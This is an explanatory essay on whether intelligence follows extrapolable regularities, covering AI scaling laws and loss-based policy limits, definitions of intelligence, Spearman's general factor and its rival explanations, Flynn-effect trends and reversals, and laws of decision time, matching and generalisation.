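# Does intelligence follow regularities that let its progress be extrapolated?

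## What would it mean for intelligence to follow laws?

Intelligence is, roughly, whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine solve problems, learn from experience and reach its goals. Psychologists have measured it in people since the early twentieth century, biologists have compared it across species, and AI companies now measure something like it in their models. Researchers in these fields have found regularities, which are stable patterns in data that people can describe and check without knowing the cause. Some of the patterns in AI are so smooth that researchers call them laws and extrapolate from them, which means fitting a pattern to past data and using it to predict cases outside the range of those data.

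Such forecasts have begun to matter for policy. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the history of the company's pretraining loss, which is a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Pachocki proposed that AI companies set limits on this loss, and that no company cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, replied with Anthropic's matching curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Such limits are useful only to the extent that the loss tracks what people fear or want from AI, and that depends on what one takes intelligence to be.

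### Definitions of intelligence

Nobody has settled the matter. In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman reported that two dozen prominent colleagues had given them divergent definitions. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about seventy and condensed them, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that observes, acts and receives a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

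Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in that environment, capped at 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. One with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, gets the highest score. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) is one of the later works that trace the definition back to AIXI. No program can compute K in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the measure's major downside is that it is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

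The formula does not depend on how an agent acquired its abilities, but François Chollet, then at Google, treated that history as central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in prior knowledge, can give a system any level of skill at a task, so the skill is little evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for. Chollet instead defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains, over some scope of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from them. For example, no one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and the skill is fair evidence of that ability. A chess program acquires its skill differently, so the same inference fails.

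*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a set of slides from 2024, Kaplan estimated that AI systems learn perhaps a thousandth as efficiently as humans, or less, but called this irrelevant because capability determines their impact.

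The two definitions are more alike than that disagreement suggests. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answer that it depends on the time allowed. Someone may solve a problem immediately just from experience, or eventually by trying every possibility. On their account, intelligence is the ability to adapt as fast as the problem permits. Both definitions therefore give credit for learning, but only Chollet's gives less credit to a learner that needs more data.

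A third approach starts from intelligence tests. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Legg and Hutter find this less facetious than it looks, because if intelligence is a general ability that affects performance on many tasks, a broad battery of tasks is a reasonable place to look for it. Psychologists have a further reason to take such a battery seriously, which is that a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for much of how people differ across mental tests.

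The choice of definition matters to a forecaster. Suppose a company trains a model on ten times as much data and its scores rise. By Boring's definition, and probably by Legg and Hutter's, the model has become more intelligent. By Chollet's, the extra data may account for the whole gain, and a smooth curve of such scores would then show how scores rise with data rather than how intelligence grows.

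### Three kinds of regularity

Claims that intelligence follows laws conflate three kinds of regularity. The first is between abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and something similar may be true of AI models. The second is between resources and performance. In AI, a formula that relates performance to model size, data or computation is called a scaling law. The third is regularity over time, or a trend.

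None of these guarantees another. The pupils in a school who read well may also tend to count well, year after year, but we can't infer from that pattern whether next year's pupils will read better than this year's. A scaling law doesn't imply a trend either. It relates performance to computation, and a trend appears only when somebody keeps buying more computation or finding better ways to use it. If every budget froze, the scaling law would still hold, but the trend due to spending would stop.

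A trend can also change pace when no other regularity has obviously failed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for the AI evaluator METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The trend over time broke, but this does not by itself show that any law relating loss to resources did, since a jump in resources, or in how well the company used them, could also have made the loss fall faster.

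Two measures of performance can diverge. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of that stage. It can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, as Kaplan notes, but forecasting the finished model's strength requires a second regularity, one for reinforcement learning.

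### Regularity and mechanism

A mechanism is the process that produces a regularity, and it explains when the regularity will hold and when it will fail. People can know about a regularity for years without knowing its mechanism. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to start-up founders, Kaplan (2025) presented METR's finding that the time horizon of AI models was then doubling about every seven months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When a listener asked why the time horizon should grow exponentially, Kaplan did not know. He guessed that a model that detects one or two more of its own mistakes might get twice as far before it gets stuck, but he discounted this explanation as "just words."

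The best-known case outside AI is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and projected another decade of the same. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and the pattern continued for decades, partly because chipmakers planned their investments around it. Processor clock speeds also rose as transistors shrank, because a smaller transistor can run at a lower voltage and so switch faster without overheating the chip, as Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974. But below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much current when they are off. Designers reached that limit in the mid-2000s, and clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz while transistor counts kept rising.

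Clock speeds rose for thirty years, and nothing in the chart showed that the rise would end. Forecasters had to understand the voltages to know what to watch. Most AI forecasting today also relies on the curve alone, and it is hard to know how to interpret a departure from it. Asked what would convince him that scaling was failing, Kaplan said he would first suspect the training, because whenever scaling had seemed broken in the previous five years, the cause was that "we were doing it wrong." This rule has worked well for engineers, but it is awkward for forecasters because the true end of the pattern would at first look like another bug.

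### Power laws, exponentials and S-curves

Most of the curves in this field take one of three shapes. One is the power law, which has the form y = a·x^k. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example of a square's area, where x is the side length and k is 2. In scaling laws, x is usually computation, y is error and k is negative. Early measurements cited in the paper put k between −0.07 and −0.35 across tasks in vision, language and audio. Halving the error takes about seven times the computation if k is −0.35, but about 20,000 times if k is −0.07.

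An exponential has the form y = a·b^t and changes by the same factor in every equal step of t. Kaplan, who came to AI from theoretical physics, recalls that when brilliant researchers told him learning converges exponentially, he asked whether it might just be a power law. The difference matters because halving an error that falls exponentially with computation always takes the same additional amount of computation, while halving one that falls as a power law takes the same multiple of all the computation used so far. If error follows a power law in computation and computation grows exponentially over time, then error falls exponentially over time. For example, if k is −0.07 and computation quadruples every year, error falls by about 9 percent a year.

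An S-curve starts out like an exponential, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling. Early on, it is therefore hard to distinguish a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles at every step from an S-curve with the same start and initial growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000.

| Step | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
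| 5 | 32 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

Through step 5 the curves differ by at most 3 percent, so a forecaster whose measurements are uncertain by 5 percent cannot tell which one produced the data. By step 10 the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve, and by step 12 it is five times as high. The forecaster also cannot tell from the early points how high the ceiling is, because an S-curve that levels off at a million fits them just as well.

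Legg and Hutter give a purer example of the problem. If an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer for the next number is 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, which is usually wise. This preference can mislead when applied to growth curves. An exponential is simpler than an S-curve because it has one fewer parameter, the ceiling, but very few things in a finite world grow without a ceiling.

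### How lawful do people think AI progress is?

Kaplan takes the most confident view. He describes the scaling trends that he and his colleagues found as "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy," and he concluded from them that AI would keep getting smarter predictably. The trends describe how performance changes with computation, data and model size, and it is a further claim that better performance on these curves means a smarter AI. His 2024 slides list the predictability of progress among the main ideas, but later describe AI as a ten-year-old field with almost no quantitative predictions.

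Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a looser claim in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", which Kaplan quotes at length. Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and that the two that seem to scale without limit are search and learning. His claim ranks methods but gives no rate of improvement, so it can't be used to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability.

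The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. *The Scaling Hypothesis* holds that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. Gwern was unsure what shape progress would take, and asked whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", a sigmoid being an S-curve, which levels off. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* concluded that the curves had not bent. Those smooth curves did not help predict what companies would do, however. Gwern later wrote that the essay's most important error was predicting that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models.

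Chollet's objection applies to all three, since a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models, measures skill. If the skill came from training data, the curve can be perfectly regular and still not measure intelligence.

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that error on unseen test data falls as a power law of computation. They consider it falsifiable, because the error could stop falling, but uninteresting, because nobody would care about the error unless it went with ability. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They find this version interesting, but argue that no result could refute it, since it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. This is a fair objection to a hypothesis that includes unpredictability in its definition. Forecasters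 need a claim between the two that could be refuted, such as that models will reach a given score on a given benchmark when their error falls to a given level.

### When is a regularity fit to project?

A projection needs a measure that means the same thing along the whole curve. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such measure. Saying that progress is exponential, or that a model was a big leap, requires a scale on which each point is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Without one, the shape of a curve depends partly on the choice of measure. Loss on a fixed text is at least calculated the same way for every model, but a drop of 0.1 may reflect a much larger gain in ability at one level of loss than at another.

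The inputs have to stay stable as well. People plot computation, but it is never the only input. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares training to astronomy, where a wider aperture and a longer exposure improve the picture only if enough light arrives, the noise inside the telescope is low and the recording medium works. A scaling law summarises what happened while the people training the models kept all such conditions in order. Extrapolating a trend over time also means assuming that the inputs will keep growing at their old pace.

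The range of the data also matters. Kaplan's rule of thumb is that a pattern that has held over many orders of magnitude will probably hold for a good while longer. This is sensible if the extrapolation is short relative to the range already observed. Five orders of magnitude of past data are decent support for extrapolating to a sixth, but poor support for an eleventh. Trends over time usually rest on much less data. The OpenAI record that Cotra and Denain analysed consists of 13 models, and its steep part is less than a year old.

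Finally, a curve should predict data that was not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability, compared how well each predicted held-out points, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. The choice of held-out points matters. If we hold out step 3 in the table above, both curves recover it almost perfectly. To tell them apart, we have to predict step 8 or step 10 from the early steps alone.

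## What regularities do human intelligence tests show?

Human intelligence tests provide the oldest evidence that different abilities are correlated. Average scores also rose for most of the twentieth century, then began to fall in several countries. Psychologists can therefore check both whether abilities correlate and whether a trend in scores continues. They have argued for decades about the causes of the correlation and the trend.

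### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a paper on "general intelligence", for which he had tested children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at an expensive preparatory school. He measured how finely they could tell apart two tones, weights or shades. He also collected exam results and teachers' opinions, and had the oldest girl in the village school rank her schoolmates by common sense. At the preparatory school, each ability in his main table correlated positively with all the others, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means a pupil's place in one doesn't help predict his place in the other.

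Spearman also noticed an order in the correlations. Classics had the highest correlations with the other subjects, followed by French, English and mathematics, and music was near the bottom whichever subject he compared it with. He argued that one common factor would produce this pattern if it contributed to every ability, but to some more than others.

We can show how the extraction works with four of his subjects. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. So we multiply the correlation of classics with mathematics by that of classics with music, and divide by that of mathematics with music. The loadings of mathematics and music cancel, which leaves the square of the loading of classics: 0.70 × 0.63 / 0.51 = 0.86. Using the other two pairs of subjects in place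 of mathematics and music gives 0.85 and 0.96. The three values average 0.894, so we estimate the loading of classics as the square root, 0.95. The table has Spearman's correlations in the upper right and the products of the estimated loadings in the lower left.

| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Music | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| English | 0.77 | | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
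| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.62 | | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Music | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.50 | | 0.65 |

Four loadings reproduce six correlations to within about 0.03. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. This share is 90 percent for classics, 42 percent for music and 64 percent on average. Many researchers now use principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance. Here that sum captures 72 percent, which is higher than the factor's 64 percent because it includes some of the variance that belongs to single tests.

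Spearman went further and concluded that general intelligence and a general power of sensory discrimination were the same thing, because the correlations between them were about 1 after he corrected for measurement error. (To check the correction, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The correlation between their hits was 0.52 before correction and 1.00 after.) The village half of this evidence came from 24 children, and Spearman wrote that his law needed far more support before anyone accepted it. He also found an exception in two Latin exercises, which had something in common that they did not share with two French ones, so similar tests overlap by more than the general factor.

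### How much the factor accounts for

The positive manifold has held up well since then. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variance due to the general factor, g, at 40 to 50 percent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts that share at 40 to 60 percent. The average correlation largely determines the share of variance. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.45, the first principal component must account for (1 + 9 × 0.45)/10, or about half, of the variance. The share also depends on the choice of tests, since a battery of similar tests will yield a bigger factor than a varied one.

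The remaining variance, about half of the total, also has a structure. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets and arranged abilities in three levels. Narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits, are at the bottom. Broad abilities are in the middle, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what people have learned from their culture). g is at the top. The successor to Carroll's model has about 16 broad abilities. The middle level is easy to see in data on 128,610 older Europeans from *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g*. Immediate and delayed recall of a word list correlate at 0.73, but either kind of recall correlates with arithmetic at only about 0.4.

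The general factor, g, is nearly the same whichever battery of tests is used to measure it, provided the battery is broad. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the general factors from three batteries that the same 436 adults had taken, and found correlations of 0.99 or higher. They repeated the comparison in 2008 with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. Nearly all of the correlations were at least 0.95, and the exceptions, the lowest at 0.77, involved a battery of only four tests, all similar visual puzzles.

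### Four explanations of the same correlations

A stable measurement need not have a single cause. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain it. Spearman thought of this capacity as mental energy. Later proposals include the speed or efficiency of neurons and a network connecting the brain's frontal and parietal regions. In all these accounts, people differ in how much of the capacity they have, every test uses it to some degree, and those with more of it tend to do better on everything. By 1916, the British educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson had used artificial scores built from dice throws to challenge the idea that an unobserved trait gives rise to test scores, though Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) write in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* that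 the idea went unchallenged for almost a century.

Thomson argued that tests correlate because they sample some of the same small processes. Suppose a mind has 100 such processes, and for each person a separate coin toss decides whether each process is good or bad. Then nobody has a general advantage, because having one good process doesn't make a person more likely to have another. A test score is the number of good processes among those the test uses. Test A uses 60 of the 100 and test B uses 50, both picked at random. About half of A's 60 will also be among B's, so the tests will share about 30. The correlation between two tests is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the product of the tests' sizes. For A and B, this is 30/√(60 × 50), or about 0.55.

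| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| B | | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| C | | | 0.35 |

All of the correlations are positive, and they fall off in the same orderly way as Spearman's. Applying his method to test A gives a squared loading of 0.55 × 0.49 / 0.45, or 0.60, which is just the share of the 100 processes that A uses. The "general factor" accounts for 45 percent of the variance on average, about as much as g does in people, and yet the example contains no general cause. (These are the results for average overlaps, and any one random draw would scatter around them.)

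Johnson's finding doesn't refute Thomson either. Ten tests that each use 40 of the 100 processes, chosen at random, will together use about 99 of them. Total scores on two such batteries would correlate at about 0.87, and the factors extracted from them would correlate more strongly.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, called mutualism. On this view abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the model, which van der Maas adapted from equations for the growth of animal populations. For ability i at level x_i, it is:

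dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i (x_i/K_i) Σ M_ij x_j

In the first term, ability i grows at a rate a_i towards its own limit K_i. The second term adds help from the other abilities, and M_ij is the strength of the help ability j gives ability i. When growth stops, each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives. With two abilities and a strength of 0.25 in each direction, a child whose limits are both 10 ends up at 13.3 on both. A child with limits of 14 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning ends up at 17.6 and 14.4. The second child reasons better only because of the higher vocabulary limit. If the two limits are independent across children and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 0.47, again about the figure for human tests. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that not every ability has to help every other, because help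 can also pass along a chain.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, modifies Thomson's idea by proposing that tests share some processes much more than others. Nearly every hard problem requires attention and working memory, but only some require spatial skill. Kovacs and Conway also treat the shared processes as a bottleneck. Suppose someone can solve a spatial puzzle only if their attention holds (probability 0.6) and their spatial skill suffices (probability 0.9). Their chance of success is 0.54. Perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 0.6, but raising attention to 0.9 would raise it to 0.81. The theory therefore predicts that tests of reasoning and working memory will have high loadings on g, and that correlations between tests will be stronger among people with weak attention, because the same bottleneck limits them on many tests. Studies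 have mostly, though not always, found stronger correlations at lower levels of ability.

Testing the same people repeatedly is more informative than comparing how well models fit one table of correlations, which cannot settle the matter because Thomson's model fits Spearman's pattern perfectly. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Only the mutualism model predicted both effects. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8, and showed by simulation that data of this kind would have favoured the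 rival models if those had been true. This is good evidence that abilities help each other develop, but it covers only two abilities and does not show that this process accounts for all of g.

Interventions would provide a stronger test. If a single capacity underlies the scores, raising it should raise each score in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor. Under mutualism, training one ability should improve others slowly, as they develop. Under process overlap theory, training attention or working memory should improve scores on many kinds of tests. Meta-analyses of working-memory training have found little lasting improvement on other kinds of tests, which counts against process overlap theory unless the training failed to change the relevant processes. The accounts also differ about when the correlations should hold. If Thomson was right, they hold for as long as tests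 use many of the same processes, and a learner built differently from a person might not show them.

### What test scores predict

The general factor, g, is strongly linked to school results. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and reported in 2007 that g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor of exam results at 16. Correlations with single outcomes later in life are lower. In a meta-analysis published the same year, Tarmo Strenze found correlations of 0.56 with the level of education people reach, 0.43 with the status of their occupation and 0.20 with income.

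Education and intelligence affect each other. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. The correlation between the two also depends on the society. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* describes a steady long-term decline among men in Norway as higher education became easier to obtain, though the correlation remains moderate to strong.

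For over two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced it to 0.31, mostly by changing a statistical correction. Employers tend to hire people with higher scores, so scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for this by scaling the correlation up. Sackett and colleagues argued that most of the studies had tested existing employees, whose range of scores was probably not much narrower than that of applicants, so the usual correction was far too large. In a later analysis of studies from this century, they found a correlation of only 0.22. Other researchers have objected that leaving out the correction makes the estimates too low.

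An applicant one standard deviation above average on the test is at the 84th percentile. With a correlation of 0.51, we would expect that person to perform at about the 69th percentile on the job. With 0.31 it is the 62nd, and with 0.22 the 59th. Tests are still useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, but they don't predict any one person's performance well. Long-accepted numbers can also be unreliable, since much of the 0.51 came from an assumption about data that nobody had collected.

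### The rise and fall of average scores

Test publishers periodically reset the average IQ to 100, which for a long time hid a large rise in scores. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed that people who took an old and a new version of a test scored higher on the old one, so the population must have improved since the old version came out. This rise, now called the Flynn effect, was about three points a decade in the twentieth century. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) found it in two ways among 1,187 twins tested in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999. Children born later scored higher on the same test, by 3.05 points a decade, and average scores dropped whenever a newer version replaced an older one.

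Extrapolating this trend of three points a decade back from 2000 to 1900 gives a difference of 30 points, so an average person in 1900 would have scored about 70 by the norms of 2000, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn did not believe that the average person in 1900 was close to intellectually disabled, and concluded that the tests could not be measuring intelligence in the ordinary sense.

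Extrapolating forwards went no better. The Norwegian military has given conscripts the same test since 1954, so a forecaster in 1993 would have had nearly forty years of annual data. Scores then stopped rising and fell. Scores also reversed in Denmark and Finland around the turn of the century, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, and *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites reports of falling scores in 13 countries in Africa, Europe and the Americas. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that German students' scores for reasoning with figures fell by about five points a decade. That was faster than scores had previously risen, and part of the fall came before the pandemic.

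Scores have risen in some populations. The older Europeans in the 22-country study gained between 0.9 and 4.0 points a decade from 2005 to 2022, depending on the test. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found gains in every part of an Austrian test between 2005 and 2018. It also describes a reported decline in France that disappeared once other researchers allowed for questions that had become harder for reasons unrelated to ability.

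In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the Oslo economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers among Norwegian men born from 1962 to 1991. They found that the differences between brothers reproduced the rise, turning point and fall in scores. Brothers have the same parents, so those born years apart should not show the trend if scores changed only because the mix of families did. The cause must therefore be something that changes within families over time. This rules out a changing mix of parents as the main explanation of the falls, although many had attributed them to immigration or to less able parents having more children. In a summary of the work, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg add that less able men were not having more children than others, and that their analysis does not identify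 which part of the environment was responsible.

### Did general ability rise?

If a single capacity had risen, the gains should have been largest on the tests with the highest loadings. Giangrande and colleagues tested this on the Louisville data. In a model where only the general factor changed, the gain was 3.10 points a decade, but 8 of the 11 subtests rose either more or less than their loadings implied. Scores rose more than expected on visual tasks such as arranging pictures, and less than expected on vocabulary. The model fitted the data rather poorly, which the researchers attributed partly to its having only one factor, so the 3.10-point estimate is less certain than the finding that the gains were uneven.

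The pattern is starker in Norway. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) separated the conscripts' test into its three parts. The rise until 1993 came mostly from puzzles that ask for the missing figure in a pattern, and the later fall came mostly from word comprehension and arithmetic. They attribute neither to a change in the general factor, g. Some psychologists call gains hollow if they don't reflect g. Giangrande and colleagues disagree, and compare such gains to the damage from iodine deficiency, which people take seriously even though it doesn't line up with g.

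Average scores can rise without changing the correlations between tests, because everyone's scores can rise while the ranking of people stays the same. Some researchers suspect that people are becoming more specialised, which would weaken the correlations. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) reports that the general factor's share of variance fell by 4 to 7 percentage points among German speakers between 2005 and 2024, while scores on all six subtests rose. Andrzejewski and colleagues found a smaller decline that could be due to chance, and the 22-country study found no consistent change. The correlations between tests have thus been much steadier than the trend in average scores, though they may not be fixed.

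Nobody has a full explanation for the reversal. Better nutrition and schooling can explain a rise that levels off, since their benefits run out, but not a fall. In Norway, the test itself may be part of the explanation, because its vocabulary has dated since 1954 and young people now calculate with their phones. The Nordic review accepts this but cautions that a real decline may also have happened. A forecaster in 1993 who had looked at the three parts of the test separately would have seen that most of the rise in the total came from one kind of puzzle, and would have had much less reason to expect the other two parts to keep up.

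## Do learning and generalisation follow laws in humans and animals?

Intelligence tests compare people with one another, whereas experimental psychologists have looked for formulas, like those in physics, that predict what a person or animal will do under given conditions. A few of these formulas fit so many experiments that psychologists call them laws. The best known describe how long a decision takes, how animals divide their effort between two sources of food, how far learning carries over to new cases, and how much faster people get with practice.

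### Decision time

In an experiment published in 1952, the British psychologist William Hick rested his fingers on ten telegraph keys, one for each of ten lamps. Every five seconds a lamp lit up at random, and he pressed its key as fast as he could. He was the only participant in this first experiment and had practised for more than 8,000 trials, according to Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, a review for designers of computer interfaces. Hick varied the number of lamps from 2 to 10 and found that his reaction time grew with its logarithm. The usual form of Hick's law is:

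T = a + b · log₂ n

Here T is the reaction time, n is the number of equally likely choices, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Hick's b was about 200 milliseconds, so reaction time rose by about that much each time the number of lamps doubled. (He got a slightly better fit with n + 1 in place of n, to allow for the possibility that no lamp would light.) A year later Ray Hyman showed that people also responded faster on average when some lamps were more likely to light than others, which made the next one easier to guess.

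Hick explained the law using Claude Shannon's new theory of communication, treating a person as a channel that transmits information at a limited rate. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming's objection that Shannon's theorem depends on sophisticated coding, which is impossible when signals arrive one at a time and each needs its own response. People still disagree about the mechanism.

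The law also holds only over a narrow range, which Liu and colleagues put at 1 to 4 bits, or 2 to 16 equally likely choices, though the range is wider in some tasks. The slope b varies greatly between tasks. It is close to zero when people read numerals aloud or press whichever key vibrates under their finger, and eye movements take the same time however many targets are possible, as Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005) note in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection*. Practice also reduces the slope. In one study it fell from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit in two months, and in another, after more than 75,000 trials, people responded almost as fast with 1,023 alternatives as with 31. We therefore can't assume that a value of b measured in one task will hold for another task, or for the same person after a few months of practice.

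### Dividing effort between two rewards

The matching law comes from three hungry pigeons at Harvard. Richard Herrnstein, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency* (1961), gave each bird two keys to peck. A separate timer for each key made food available at irregular intervals, and the food then waited for the bird's next peck on that key. In one condition the intervals averaged 9 minutes on one key and 1.8 minutes on the other, so the first key supplied a sixth of the food. The birds made roughly a sixth of their pecks there. If B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys and R₁ and R₂ the numbers of rewards, then:

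B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

The largest deviation from matching was only about 8 percent. But this precision depended on a rule that no peck earned food in the first 1.5 seconds after a bird changed keys. Without the delay, two birds that got about 66 percent of their food from one key made only 50 and 56 percent of their pecks there. Herrnstein suspected that food had sometimes arrived just after a switch and so had rewarded switching itself. He also thought that a longer delay might raise the share of pecks on the richer key above its share of the food.

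In 1974 William Baum proposed a more general form of the matching law, B₁/B₂ = c(R₁/R₂)^s, in which c measures the animal's bias towards one key and s its sensitivity to the difference in rewards. Perfect matching requires both to be 1. Values of s around 0.8 are common. If one key gave four times as much food as the other, an unbiased animal with that sensitivity would peck it only about three times as often. The general form fits many more experiments, partly because it has two adjustable constants and so rules out fewer results.

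The matching law also doesn't establish how the birds choose. Herrnstein proposed that a pigeon need not compare the keys. If it pecks each key at a rate proportional to the food it gets there, the constant of proportionality cancels, and each key's share of the pecks equals its share of the food. Alternatively, the bird may be getting as much food as it can, which includes pecking the poorer key occasionally because food that becomes available there waits to be collected. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, showed that matching and maximising both predict a linear relation between the response rates on any two schedules of a broad class, so we can't tell from that relation which rule the animal follows.

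### Generalising from one example

A bird that falls ill after eating a green caterpillar has to decide whether to eat the next one, which is slightly yellower. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for such cases. The probability of treating a new stimulus like the old one is:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

The distance d is measured on a map that places stimuli close together if people or animals treat them as alike, and k sets how quickly generalisation falls off with distance. Shepard built the map from the responses themselves, but he used only their rank order, so the method did not force the curve to be exponential. He plotted twelve sets of data from people and pigeons, for stimuli such as colours, shapes and speech sounds, and the curves were all close to exponential.

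Shepard also had an explanation. Suppose the learner assumes that the consequence (illness, for the bird) applies to a range of stimuli that includes the one it met. If the range has width s and could lie anywhere around that stimulus, another stimulus at distance d falls inside it with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. For example, if the range is 4 units wide, a stimulus 1 unit away has a three-in-four chance of being inside. The learner doesn't know the width, so it has to average over the possibilities. If it gives width s the probability density k²se^(−ks), the average is:

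g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) · k²se^(−ks) ds = e^(−kd), for s from d to infinity

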